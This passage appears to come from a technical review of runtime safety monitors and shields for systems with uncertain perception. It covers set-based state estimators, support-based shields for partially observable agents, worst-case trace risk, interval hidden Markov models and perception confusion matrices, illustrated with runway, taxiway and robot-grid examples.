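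### A reading outside the error bound

The set is certain to contain the true state only while every error stays within its bound. Suppose the corridor sensor reads 16 instead of 13.5. That reading puts the robot in [15, 17], which does not overlap the prediction of [11, 14], so no possible position is left. This doesn't show whether the sensor or the motion model is at fault, but the monitor can raise an alarm or block every action. Engineers also use these estimators to detect faults.

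Now suppose the robot is at 11.5 and the sensor reads 14.5, an error of 3 metres. The reading allows [13.5, 15.5], and the intersection with the prediction is [13.5, 14]. This interval excludes the true position, yet nothing signals an error. It is also only half a metre wide, a third of the width left by the correct reading, so the estimate is more precise despite being wrong. If the robot must not turn before the 13-metre mark, the shield would let it turn 1.5 metres too early. With the robot at 11.5, any reading above 12.5 and up to 15 excludes the true position without signalling an error.

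The next reading may or may not expose the mistake. The monitor predicts [14.5, 16], but the robot is between 12.5 and 13.5. A correct reading below 13.5 rules out every predicted position and reveals the mistake one step late. But if the robot is at 13.5 and the sensor reads 14.4, which is within its error bound, the monitor keeps [14.5, 15.4] and the mistake goes undetected again.

The equations of Bertsekas and Rhodes show the same effect. They first considered a system in which the initial uncertainty, the disturbances and the sensor errors share one fixed budget over the whole run. The possible states then form an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse:

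(x − x̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̂) ≤ 1 − δ²

The centre x̂ and the matrix Σ follow the equations of a Kalman filter. δ² is the sum of the squared differences between the readings and their predicted values, weighted by the sensor's accuracy. A reading far from its predicted value increases δ² and so shrinks the ellipsoid, because it uses up part of the total error allowed and leaves less for other errors. If δ² exceeds 1, no state fits the readings, so at least one assumption must be false.

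A manufacturer can often give a maximum error for a distance sensor, but nobody can give one for a neural network that interprets images. *Comparison of Guaranteed State Estimators for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Althoff and Rath, 2021) suggests finding error bounds by conformance checking, which compares a model with recorded behaviour. These bounds cover the recordings, but the network may make a larger error on a new image.

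Widening the bound makes each reading less useful. With a bound of 3 metres, the misreading of 14.5 would have left [11.5, 14], which contains the true position but is only half a metre narrower than the prediction. A network that can mistake any position for any other has no useful bound. Safety filters for continuous motion that assume a bounded estimation error have the same problem.

### Shapes for several quantities

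With one quantity, the set is an interval and the monitor stores two numbers. With several, the exact set can have a shape that no fixed list of numbers describes, so the monitor encloses it in a simpler shape. Enlarging the set in this way cannot exclude the true state, but it can cause the shield to block safe actions. The usual shapes compare as follows, assuming linear motion:

| Shape | Prediction | Intersection with a reading | Main drawback |
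|---|---|---|---|
| Box (one interval per quantity) | Usually enlarged | Exact if the sensor measures one quantity directly | Ignores relations between quantities |
| Ellipsoid | Enlarged | Enlarged | Often far too large |
| Zonotope | Exact | Enlarged | Always symmetric about its centre |
| Constrained zonotope | Exact | Exact | Slow to give the range of one quantity |

A zonotope is the shape formed by adding line segments around a centre. In the plane, two segments give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations that cut parts of the shape away, so it can represent any bounded shape with flat sides. In one example in *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (2019), the sets computed with constrained zonotopes had, on average, 51.4 per cent of the radius of those the same method computed with plain zonotopes.

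Althoff and Rath compared these shapes on a car changing lanes at 15 metres per second, with a new reading every 10 milliseconds. Two ellipsoidal methods that predict and intersect gave ranges for the car's rate of turn 293 and 486 times as wide as the tightest result. Seven of the eight zonotope methods of this kind gave ranges at most 1.6 times as wide as the tightest.

Constrained zonotopes gave the tightest sets overall and took about 3.4 milliseconds per step. However, computing the range of a single quantity took another 492 milliseconds, compared with 0.1 for a plain zonotope. A shield that checks the car's distance from the lane centre needs such a range, and would get it about 49 readings too late.

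With nonlinear motion, the prediction also has to be enlarged, and the best shape depends on the system. Holzinger and Althoff (2026) tested 14 methods in *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*. The ellipsoidal method gave the tightest sets for a mildly nonlinear oscillator but failed on a strongly nonlinear version. For a chain of 30 water tanks, an interval method was the tightest, and only three methods completed all 100 steps. Some of the others failed because their sets grew to include negative water levels, where the outflow formula is undefined. Three methods took longer than the half-second between readings, though Holzinger and Althoff note that better code could speed them up.

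### A finite list of states

When a system has a finite list of states, the monitor needs no geometric shape. It can keep the support, the set of states that remain possible, exactly. After an action a and an output o, the support B becomes

B′ = {s′ : Z(o|s′) > 0, and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B}

This is the belief update with every positive probability replaced by "possible". Junges and colleagues show that the time for one update grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, and that the memory grows in proportion to the number of states. In their version the monitor may not know which action occurred, for example what a driver on the ground chose to do, so it includes the results of every possible action. The risk is then the highest risk of any state in the support:

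R = max r(s), taken over all s in B

They illustrate this with the aircraft that approaches a runway while a vehicle may be crossing. The vehicle can be on the right, in the middle or on the left, and the aircraft passes through zones 2, 1 and 0 as it comes closer. Suppose perception outputs "right", "middle" and "left" in turn, as if the vehicle had crossed. Four states remain possible, with the vehicle in the middle or on the left and the aircraft in zone 1 or zone 0. The state with the vehicle in the middle and the aircraft in zone 0 is very dangerous, so the monitor reports its risk, even though the latest output makes that state less likely.

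The perception model affects a support only through its zero probabilities, because an output can rule out a state only if it never occurs in that state. This is a severe restriction for learned perception. In the TaxiNet table of heading errors, outputs 0 and 1 occur in all three true classes, so neither rules anything out. Output 2 rules out class 1, but only because the table has a zero there, and the true rate may not be zero. If the designers replace such zeros with small positive rates, no output rules out any heading, and the support depends only on the starting state and the actions.

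### Shields that use supports

A simple shield could admit an action if the state-based table allows it in every state of the support. However, this rule can leave the system with no allowed action. Suppose only "left" is safe in state 1 and only "right" is safe in state 2. Then no action is safe for the support {1, 2}. A shield has to prevent the system from reaching that support, so it must look ahead from support to support rather than from state to state.

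*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) builds shields of this kind for learning agents. It treats each support as a node in a graph. An action leads from one node to several others, one for each output that may follow. A support is winning if some way of choosing actions from there will, with probability one, avoid every unsafe state and eventually reach a goal. The winning region is the set of all winning supports, though the researchers also use the term for any smaller set of them. The shield allows an action only if every support that may follow it is in the region.

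If the only aim were to avoid danger, a designer could in principle find the region by elimination. The procedure starts with all supports that contain no unsafe state, then repeatedly deletes each support from which every action might lead outside the remaining collection, until nothing changes. But a model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 supports, or 65,535 for 16 states and about 137 billion for 37. In the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the model. Carr and colleagues used a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for solutions to large sets of logical conditions, and computed each of their shields within a few minutes. This computation takes place before deployment, and at runtime the shield only updates the support and checks whether the next supports are in the region.

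### Why the exact probabilities do not matter

Carr and colleagues use an earlier result that if two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning or neither is. The probability of a path to an unsafe state is a product of transition probabilities. If all of them are positive, so is the product, and the requirement of zero risk fails however small the product is. Safety therefore depends only on which transitions are possible. The goal requirement also depends only on this, because an agent that always keeps at least some fixed chance of reaching the goal within a certain number of steps will eventually reach it.

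A designer therefore needs to know which transitions can happen, but not how often. If the model has exactly the same possible transitions as the real system, its shield is valid for that system whatever the true probabilities are. If the requirement only concerns avoiding danger, the model may also include transitions that never happen, though these make the shield more cautious than necessary. (One sentence in the paper states this condition the wrong way round, but the definition and the theorem are clear.) Omitting a possible transition is dangerous because the support can then miss states that the real system can reach, such as those in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. Omitting a possible perception error is also dangerous, because the proofs assume that the model and the real system have the same observation probabilities.

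A shield that only has to avoid danger can do so by blocking every action, so Carr and colleagues also require that the goal remain reachable. This keeps the agent out of dead ends, but it does not make the agent go to the goal. They prove that the agent will get there if it keeps trying every action the shield allows, though their proof does not bound how long this takes.

They tested the shields on six simulated grid tasks, such as crossing a grid with obstacles or avoiding moving robots. Over 5,000 episodes, a learning agent without a shield broke the safety rule an average of 3,153 times per task during learning and 1,023 times afterwards. An agent with a shield never broke it, which follows from the proof because the simulated world had the same possible transitions as the shield's model. The tests confirm that the software works, but they don't show that anyone could write such a model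 for a real street.

Comparing what the agent learned is more informative. When the researchers removed the shield suddenly after 1,000 episodes, there were 1,867 violations during learning and 502 afterwards. When they phased it out gradually, there were 27 during learning and 5 afterwards. Agents also learned faster with a shield in several tasks, because fewer of their episodes ended in a crash. In the obstacle task, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one.

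In one task, an agent can recover some freedom to move by scanning. It has to reach a goal while avoiding a moving robot that it cannot always see, and it can scan to find out where the robot is. At one point the shield blocks moves to the south and east, and the agent scans instead, which reduces the support (the set of states that are still possible).

### Checking a planner's actions

Some systems plan as they go instead of following a learned rule. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds a support-based shield to a planner that simulates thousands of possible futures before each step and picks the action with the highest average reward. The planner represents its belief with particles, and the shield treats the states of those particles as the support.

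In their example, a robot moves across a slippery grid. Each move takes it one square with probability 0.8 and two squares with probability 0.2. The robot starts in the first square of the top row and moves east. There is an obstacle in the fifth square of that row. After the first move, the robot may be in the second or third square. Another move east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth, so the shield blocks the move. If the belief is 0.8 for the second square and 0.2 for the third, the chance of hitting the obstacle on this move is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. A single-belief shield that checked only this move and required a 0.95 probability of safety would allow it.

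Sheng and colleagues built four versions of the shield by combining two ways of computing the winning region with two ways of checking actions. A centralised shield computes the region from the whole model, while a factored shield divides the model into parts, such as rooms, and computes a region for each. Prior pruning removes unsafe actions once, before the simulations start. On-the-fly backtracking also checks every simulated step, so that the planner does not base its rewards on futures that the shield would later block.

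Dividing the model makes larger problems manageable but can exclude safe situations. In one grid, a robot stands just inside a room where moving east or south might cause a collision. It can safely return to the previous room and try again until it happens to slide past the dangerous spot. A centralised shield classifies this situation as safe, but a factored shield does not, because neither room's region includes a plan that goes back and forth between the rooms.

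Without a shield, the planner reached unsafe states in all nine test problems. None of the four versions did so in any problem for which the computation finished, over ten runs each. The centralised region was not ready after an hour in three of the nine, while the factored version handled a model with 1.2 million states. The largest problem of each type gave these results, where reaching the goal earns 1,000 points and each step costs some:

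| Problem | States | Average score, no shield | Factored, prior pruning | Factored, on-the-fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 82 | 974 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuelling | 1,081 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Collecting rocks | 1.2 million | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

The on-the-fly shield greatly improved the planner's score in the refuelling problem but cut it by nearly half in the rocks problem. The extra planning time was small in absolute terms, and Sheng and colleagues call it negligible, but in the smallest rocks problem the time per step doubled from 0.16 to at least 0.32 seconds.

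The particles weaken the guarantee because, as Sheng and colleagues acknowledge, they may miss an unsafe state, and the shield then checks a set that is too small. Ten runs without a violation cannot rule out such a rare failure. Carr and colleagues avoid the problem by updating the support exactly, but their method requires a list of all possible transitions, whereas this planner needs only a simulator.

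### Equal weight for likely and unlikely states

A support-based shield blocks an action that is unsafe in even one possible state, whether that state has a probability of 0.49 or 0.0001. A single-belief shield with a threshold of 0.95 would block the action at 0.49 but allow it at 0.0001.

In the second case, the support-based shield blocks 9,999 safe actions for every unsafe one. If an unsafe action is 19 times as bad as a needless block, the ratio that corresponds to a threshold of 0.95, blocking does about 500 times as much expected harm as admitting. Blocking is better only if an unsafe action is at least 9,999 times as bad. The shield blocks an action whenever it has a positive probability of being unsafe, however small, so no finite ratio of harms can justify the rule in all cases.

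Carr and colleagues observed the effect in the task with the moving robot. Their shield blocked moves that were very unlikely to cause a collision. Agents without a shield made these moves, rarely collided as a result, and scored almost as well as shielded agents.

To remove states from the support once their probability falls below some small limit, designers would need the probabilities that supports were meant to avoid. A wrong emission probability could then again rule out a pedestrian who is really there. A monitor that keeps a set of probability distributions can distinguish a state with probability 0.49 from one with probability 0.0001 without relying on an exact value for either.

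## Worst-case risk when the surroundings are only partly predictable

A single-belief filter needs a probability for everything that may happen, while a monitor that tracks only the support uses no probabilities. In many systems, only some of the probabilities are known. Engineers can measure how often a perception network misreads a vehicle's position, for example, but they may not know how often a driver will cross a runway in front of a landing aircraft. Junges and colleagues developed monitors for this mixture of known probabilities and unknown choices, with the landing aircraft as their main example.

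### One history, many beliefs

The full model tracks the vehicle's position and the aircraft's zone, as before, and adds perception error rates that fall sharply as the aircraft gets close. The vehicle's movement depends on whether the driver notices the aircraft's progress and whether he receives an order to wait. These two conditions give four possible cases at each step, each with its own transition probabilities. The monitor has no information about which case applies or how likely each one is.

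A scheduler is a rule that picks one of the cases at every step, either based on everything that has happened so far or at random with fixed probabilities. Under one fixed scheduler, the model is purely probabilistic and the ordinary belief update produces exactly one belief. The monitor has to cover every scheduler, so a single history of readings produces a set of beliefs.

Suppose perception again outputs "right", "middle" and "left" in turn. The model has only one starting state, with the vehicle on the right and the aircraft in zone 2. Take first the scheduler under which the driver always notices the aircraft and never receives an order to wait. By the second output the aircraft is in zone 1, and the vehicle has either stayed on the right or moved to the middle, each with probability 1/2. The network outputs "middle" with probability 1/3 in the first position and 3/4 in the second,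 so the belief that the vehicle is in the middle is

(1/2 · 3/4) / (1/2 · 3/4 + 1/2 · 1/3) = 9/13

Under this scheduler, the probability after the third output that the vehicle is on the left and the aircraft is in zone 0 is 0.999. The dangerous state, with the vehicle in the middle and the aircraft in zone 0, has probability 0.0001. Under another scheduler, a driver who is still on the right at the second step does not notice the aircraft. The safe state then has probability 0.9712, and the state with the vehicle in the middle and the aircraft still in zone 1 has probability 0.0287.

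The trace risk is the highest expected risk over all schedulers σ:

R(τ) = max_σ Σ_s b_σ(s) · r(s)

Here τ is the trace (the sequence of outputs so far), b_σ is the belief that scheduler σ leads to, and r(s) is the risk in state s. Suppose the risk is 1 with the vehicle in the middle and the aircraft in zone 0, 0.3 with the vehicle in the middle and the aircraft in zone 1, and 0 with the vehicle on the left. The first scheduler gives an expected risk of 0.0001 and the second about 0.0087, so the trace risk is at least 0.0087. A monitor that kept only the support would report a risk of 1.

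The maximum counts all schedulers equally, including those that make the observed trace very improbable. Suppose a driver who obeys orders would produce the trace with probability 0.2 and leave a risk of 0.01, while a driver who ignores them would produce it with probability 0.001 and leave a risk of 0.9. The trace risk is 0.9. Even if half of all drivers ignored orders, the trace would make an obedient driver far more likely, and the expected risk would be only about 0.014. Using the maximum protects against a driver whose behaviour nobody has measured, but it can raise an alarm because of behaviour that the readings make very unlikely.

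### Corners of the belief set

Schedulers can mix their choices in any proportion, so there are infinitely many of them, but the monitor does not have to examine them all. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and each additional state adds a dimension. If a scheduler chooses at random between two plans, the resulting belief lies on the straight line between the beliefs the two plans produce. Its expected risk is a weighted average of their risks, so it cannot exceed the larger one. The highest risk therefore occurs at a corner of the belief set, a belief that is not an average of others in the set.

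In a small example by Junges and colleagues, the model emits the same output twice. The possible beliefs then range from certainty that the system is in state s₁ to a probability of 3/4 for s₁ and 1/4 for s₃. If the risks in these states were 0.1 and 0.8, the expected risk would range from 0.1 to 0.275, and checking the two end points, or corners, would be enough to find the maximum. The corners after the next output also come only from the current corners, so a filter can keep those and discard the beliefs in between.

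However, the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose a vehicle enters one of n hangars with equal probability, and the driver then parks either near the door or at the back. The outputs reveal neither the hangar nor the parking place. The model has 2n + 1 states: one starting state and two parking places in each hangar. The driver's plan specifies "door" or "back" for each hangar, so there are 2ⁿ possible plans. Each plan produces a different belief, which assigns probability 1/n to one place in each hangar. None of these beliefs is an average of the others, because an average would put some probability on both places in at least one hangar. Three hangars give 7 states and 8 corners, while 20 hangars give 41 states and more than a million corners.

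Junges and colleagues prove that a monitor can underestimate later risk if it saves memory by dropping the corners that currently have a low risk. In the hangar example, suppose later events endanger the vehicle if it is near the door in the first hangar, or at the back in the second or third. One of the eight plans puts the vehicle in danger whichever hangar it entered, so the trace risk is 1. If the monitor has dropped the belief for that plan, every remaining belief places the vehicle safely in at least one hangar, and the highest risk the monitor can report is 2/3. With other events, a different plan would be the one that is dangerous in every hangar, so the monitor has to keep all eight beliefs.

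The monitor also cannot safely round small probabilities down to zero. In the example with s₁ and s₃, suppose it treats the probability of 1/4 for s₃ as zero. If the third output can occur only after s₃, the monitor then assigns probability zero to the trace it has just observed.

Dropping a much smaller entry can cause just as large an error, for the same reason that a particle filter fails when it has lost a rare state and a later output is evidence for that state. Limiting the size of the dropped probabilities therefore does not by itself limit the error in the risk.

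### Unrolling the model along the trace

A filter needs so many corners because it has to allow for every possible continuation of the trace. The second algorithm of Junges and colleagues computes the highest risk for one observed trace at a time. In the hangar example, where the risk of each parking place is known, the monitor takes the riskier of the door and the back in each of the 20 hangars. This requires 20 comparisons instead of a list of a million beliefs.

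For a general model, the algorithm builds a new Markov decision process in which the unknown choices appear as actions:

1. It splits every state that can produce several outputs, so that each new state has exactly one. A state that gives output 0 with probability 1/4 and output 1 with probability 3/4 becomes two states, and the transitions into it divide in the same proportion.
2. It makes one copy of the states for each output in the trace. Every transition leads from one copy to the next, so the model records how many steps have passed.
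3. It adds two final states, "danger" and "safe". From a state s in the last copy, the system moves to "danger" with probability r(s) and to "safe" otherwise. If the risks are not already between 0 and 1, the algorithm rescales them first.
4. It redirects every path whose output does not match the trace back to the start.
5. It computes the highest probability of ever reaching "danger", over all ways of choosing the actions.

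The fourth step replaces Bayes' theorem. Under a fixed scheduler, suppose an attempt matches the whole trace and ends in danger with probability p, and matches the whole trace and ends safely with probability q. All other attempts start again, so the system eventually reaches "danger" with probability p / (p + q), which is the probability of danger given the trace.

The landing example shows that this agrees with the belief update. Starting from the first output, 3/8 of attempts have the vehicle in the middle and produce the output "middle", and another 1/6 produce it with the vehicle on the right. The remaining 11/24 start again. The fraction of matching attempts with the vehicle in the middle is therefore (3/8) / (3/8 + 1/6), which is again 9/13.

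The new model is only polynomially larger than the old one, and linear programming finds the highest probability in polynomial time. The search can be limited to schedulers that make one definite choice for each state and step. The main drawback is that the model grows with every output, even when a filter would need to store only one or two beliefs.

### Filtering and unrolling compared

Junges and colleagues generated 50 random traces of up to 500 outputs for each test problem, and gave the monitor one second to compute the risk after each output. In the AIRPORT problems, an aircraft lands as described above, and version B adds a sensor whose condition changes at random. In REFUEL, a robot on a grid with charging stations must not run out of battery. In the EVADE problems, two robots might collide. The monitor cannot observe the other robot's intended direction in EVADE-I, and in EVADE-V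 it can observe the other robot only within a limited range.

The filter carried the corners forward and used a solver to discard beliefs that were not corners. The unrolling method ran with an exact solver and with a faster one that approaches the answer by repeated approximation. The table gives the number of traces, out of 50, that each method completed up to the 500th output:

| Problem | States | Filtering | Unrolling, exact solver | Unrolling, faster solver |
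|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRPORT-A | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| AIRPORT-B, smaller | 20,232 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| AIRPORT-B, larger | 41,820 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| REFUEL-A | 45,073 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| REFUEL-B | 90,145 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| EVADE-I | 377,101 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
| EVADE-V, smaller | 1,001 | 25 | 50 | 47 |
| EVADE-V, larger | 2,161 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

Filtering did not reach the 100th output on any AIRPORT-B trace. Unrolling with the faster solver completed every trace, and on the larger version of AIRPORT-B it took an average of 0.9 seconds to process all 500 outputs.

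Whether filtering succeeds depends on how many states remain possible after a trace and how much the unknown choices affect their probabilities. Model size does not explain the failures, since filtering completed every trace on the largest problem but only one trace on a problem with 2,161 states. In AIRPORT-A and REFUEL-A, the choices hardly change the belief, so the filter had only a few corners to store. It also had to discard the other beliefs, and without this step it completed no AIRPORT-A traces and only one REFUEL-A trace.

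The faster solver's repeated approximations converge slowly when a trace is very improbable, because nearly every path in the unrolled model then returns to the start. This explains why the exact solver can do better on some problems, such as the larger EVADE-V. Slow convergence on such traces is a problem for a safety monitor, because an emergency may well begin with an unusual sequence of readings.

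*Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) removes the loops that cause this problem. Instead of sending paths back to the start, it gives each path a score that depends on the alarm threshold λ. A path that matches the trace scores 1 − λ if it ends in danger and −λ if it ends safely. A path that does not match scores 0. The trace risk exceeds λ exactly when some scheduler has a positive expected score.

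If the vehicle being in the middle counts as danger and the threshold λ is 0.6, the expected score for the scheduler in the landing example is 3/8 · 0.4 − 1/6 · 0.6 = 0.05. The score is positive because the probability of danger, 9/13 or about 0.69, is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the score would be slightly negative.

An unrolled model without restarts has no loops, so one backward pass finds the highest expected score in time proportional to the model's size. One pass is enough for a monitor that only has to decide whether to raise an alarm. To find the risk itself, the method repeats the pass with different thresholds and halves the remaining range each time, so nine passes are enough for an accuracy of 0.001. Češka and colleagues report that their method was up to several orders of magnitude faster than the restart method on problems that included runtime monitoring.

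All these measurements concern computing time. Junges and colleagues did not test how often the trace risk would raise needless alarms, but the example of the disobedient driver suggests that such alarms could be common.

### Ranges instead of free choices

Data about the unknown choices can greatly reduce the worst-case risk. In the example above, if recordings show that at most 5 per cent of drivers ignore an order to wait, the highest risk consistent with the trace falls from 0.9 to about 0.01. The monitor still needs only an upper limit on the share of disobedient drivers, not an exact figure.

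Skurka and colleagues build monitors on this principle. Their interval hidden Markov model gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each transition and each starting state, so it stands for a whole set of ordinary hidden Markov models. The monitor reports the highest expected risk that any model in the set assigns to the trace:

M(τ) = max_H R_H(τ)

R_H(τ) is the expected risk under model H. The framework also covers uncertain perception, because designers can include the perception output in the state, which turns unknown error rates into unknown transition probabilities.

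A monitor is cautious if, for every trace, it reports at least as high a risk as the ideal monitor, which knows the true model. M is cautious if the true model lies within all the intervals, because M then takes the maximum risk over a set of models that includes the true one. A cautious monitor can still fail to raise an alarm before a crash, because the ideal monitor's estimate may also have been below the alarm threshold.

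A three-state example shows the calculation. The system starts in s₀. State s₀ always gives the output "blue", while s₁ and s₂ always give "orange". From s₀ the system moves to s₁ with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and to s₂ with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. From s₁ it either stays there or returns to s₀, each with probability 0.5. State s₂ violates the safety requirement, and once the system enters s₂ it never leaves. The monitor has to estimate the probability that the system is in s₂ now or will be after one more step.

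After "blue" and "orange", the system is in s₁ or s₂. The risk in s₁ is 0, because s₂ is two steps away, so the total risk is the probability of s₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The cautious monitor reports 0.3. If the next output is "orange" again, s₂ becomes more likely, since the system would have left s₁ half the time. The upper limit of the risk rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 · 0.5), or about 0.46, and the lower limit rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · 0.5), or about 0.18. So an output can widen the range of possible risks as well as raise it.

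For larger models, the monitor treats the choice of a probability within each interval as an unknown action and unrolls the resulting model along the trace, as before. Each copy in the unrolled model may use a different value from the same interval, even though the real system might have one fixed probability. This extra freedom can only raise the reported risk, so the estimate remains conservative.

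### Learning the intervals

The designers first have to list the states and decide which transitions are possible, for example from the laws of motion. The learner then estimates the intervals from simulated runs in which it can see the true states. Skurka and colleagues start with a wide interval for every transition and give it a strength n, the number of earlier observations that it counts for. If the system has since visited a state N times and taken the transition k times, the new limits are

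lower′ = (n · lower + k) / (n + N), upper′ = (n · upper + k) / (n + N)

The strength is also a range. The learner uses the upper end of this range when the new frequencies agree with the existing intervals and the lower end when they do not, so an interval that contradicts the data carries less weight. After each update, the learner adds N to both ends of the strength range.

For example, a transition's probability might start with an interval from 0.05 to 0.95 and a strength of 5 to 10. If the system visits the state 20 times and never takes the transition, the observed frequency of zero is outside the interval. The learner therefore uses a strength of 5, and the new interval runs from 0.01 to 0.19. An estimate based only on the observed frequency would be zero, which would rule out the transition.

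Random runs visit some states far more often than others, so the intervals soon narrow for common states but stay wide for rare ones. To direct the sampling, Skurka and colleagues compute the lowest and highest risk for a set of test traces. As long as the average difference between the two exceeds the designers' limit, the learner picks the traces with the largest differences, finds states that the system may have passed through, and starts new simulated runs from those states.

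Directed sampling helped more on some test problems than on others. In one version of EVADE-V, the monitor's final risk estimates differed from the ideal ones by an average of 0.047 with directed sampling and 0.075 without it. Directed sampling needed to explore only about two thirds as many states to match the monitor from undirected sampling. In a small AIRPORT problem, the two differences were nearly equal, at 0.012 and 0.014.

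### Comparison with other learned monitors

Skurka and colleagues compared their monitor with two others that learn to predict risk from the outputs, without a model of the system. One uses regression, and the other combines a neural network with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set margins around new predictions. The researchers trained each monitor ten times and usually tested it on 500 traces.

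They calculated the share of unsafe traces that each monitor missed and the share of safe traces for which it raised an alarm, and averaged both over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the "coarse" problems, the learner lacked access to some of the state variables. The last problem is a version of snakes and ladders in which reaching the final square counts as the violation.

| Problem | Measure | Ideal | Interval model | Regression | Conformal |
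|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRPORT-A, small | Missed | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.748 | 0.383 |
| | False alarms | 0.164 | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.503 |
| AIRPORT-A, small, coarse | Missed | 0.713 | 0.675 | 0.754 | 0.317 |
| | False alarms | 0.167 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 0.591 |
| Snakes and ladders, coarse | Missed | 0.689 | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.506 |
| | False alarms | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.493 |

The missed shares look high because the average includes very high thresholds, at which hardly any trace causes an alarm. A trace with an estimated risk of 0.3 causes no alarm at any threshold above 0.3, which is 70 per cent of the range. One minus the missed share is therefore the average risk the monitor reported for unsafe traces, and the false-alarm share is the average it reported for safe ones. In the first problem, the ideal monitor reported an average of 0.275 for unsafe traces and 0.164 for safe ones.

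The interval monitor stayed close to these values and was slightly more cautious. Regression underestimated the risk of unsafe traces in all three problems. The conformal monitor missed the fewest unsafe traces, but only because its estimates were high for all traces. In the game, its estimates averaged 0.494 for unsafe traces and 0.493 for safe ones, so they barely distinguished the two. Skurka and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's design, which assumes that the system's movements are not random.

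The interval monitor had an advantage in the comparison because its learner knew which states and transitions were possible. The results show the value of this knowledge, but not how a monitor would perform if its designers were wrong about what was possible.

Comparing the interval model with an ordinary hidden Markov model, learned from simple counts, isolates the effect of the intervals. In the smaller EVADE-V problem, the ordinary model had an average missed share of 0.761, the same as the ideal monitor, against 0.706 for the interval model. The ordinary model matched the ideal monitor on average because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. This overestimation raised the average false-alarm share from 0.171 to 0.214.

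Most of the ordinary model's underestimates were small. Skurka and colleagues showed that they can be large by building a problem with 15 sections that are increasingly hard to reach, each with a distinctive trace. The ordinary model had few samples from the rarest sections and sometimes estimated a low risk for very dangerous traces. The intervals for those sections were still wide, so the interval monitor overestimated the risk instead.

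The extra caution also takes more computing time. In the larger EVADE-V problem, with 2,161 states, one risk estimate took 20 milliseconds with the interval model and 1.8 with the ordinary one. Learning took about 110 seconds with the interval model and 9 with the ordinary one.

The method did not scale well to larger models. On an AIRPORT problem with 10,760 states, none of the learned monitors produced estimates close to the ideal ones, and on another with 21,520 states, learning did not finish within 12 hours. Junges and colleagues had monitored a version with 41,820 states in real time, but they gave their monitor the model, so it did not have to be learned. In these problems, learning a good model was harder than computing the worst case from it. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations were too rare in the simulated runs.

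### When the true model lies outside the intervals

The proof that the interval monitor is cautious assumes that every true probability lies within its interval. The learning method guarantees this only in the limit of infinite data, when the intervals shrink to the true values. After any finite number of runs, an interval may have narrowed too soon and exclude the true probability.

Suppose the true probability of a transition is 0.2, and the learner starts from the same interval as before, 0.05 to 0.95 with a strength of 10. After one batch of 990 visits, the new interval is only 0.009 wide, but the observed frequency typically differs from 0.2 by about 0.013. Under the binomial distribution, the interval misses the true value nearly three times out of four. The width is inversely proportional to the number of visits, while the random error is inversely proportional only to its square root,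 so more data makes a miss more likely, though smaller.

The interval monitors in the experiments still overestimated the risk for nearly all traces. One likely reason is that the maximum uses the least favourable values in many intervals at once, which can compensate for a few intervals that are slightly off. This compensation is not guaranteed. The rule for stopping the sampling cannot detect the problem either, because it checks whether the lowest and highest risks are close together, which they can be even when both are wrong.

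Missing state variables cause a different failure. In the coarse version of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor underestimated the risk for a significant number of traces, and at some thresholds it missed more unsafe traces than the ideal monitor. If the learner merges two situations with different risks into one state, a single set of transition probabilities may be unable to describe both, however wide the intervals are.

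## From perception test data to bounds on error

Learned intervals like those of Skurka and colleagues may exclude the true probability after any finite amount of data. For perception errors, designers can instead run the network on images whose true state they know, count its mistakes, and calculate intervals that contain the true error rates with a known probability.

### Counting errors state by state

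The earlier table of TaxiNet's heading errors came from counts of this kind. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the network's numerical outputs into classes, and counted how often each output class occurred for each true class in their 11,108 labelled images. These counts form a confusion matrix. If C(s, o) is the number of images with true state s and output o, dividing it by the total for that true state gives the emission probability:

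Z(o|s) = C(s, o) / Σ_o′ C(s, o′)

They did the same for distance from the centre line, with these counts:

| True position | Images | Output: far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 101 | 145 | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 2,693 | 11 | 992 | 1,686 | 4 | 0 |
| Centre | 4,084 | 0 | 40 | 3,440 | 604 | 0 |
| Right | 3,304 | 0 | 4 | 1,119 | 2,173 | 8 |
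| Far right | 629 | 0 | 0 | 151 | 254 | 224 |

The network was right 84 per cent of the time on the centre line but only 25 per cent at the far left, close to the edge of the taxiway, where its most frequent output was "centre". It was therefore least reliable in the positions where a wrong turn is most dangerous. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training images came mainly from runs in which the aircraft followed the centre line.

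Any filter in front of the monitor changes the table. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard to TaxiNet that rejects images the network probably misreads. It rejected 68 of the 398 far-left images, 48 of which the network had read as "centre". A monitor that receives only the outputs that pass the guard needs a table made from the remaining images. The network read 32 per cent of the 330 remaining far-left images as "centre", compared with 38 per cent of all 398.

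### Errors that occur together

The table gives the probability of a single error, but not of several in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same in operation. Real images from one taxi run are not independent, because the lighting usually stays the same from one second to the next.

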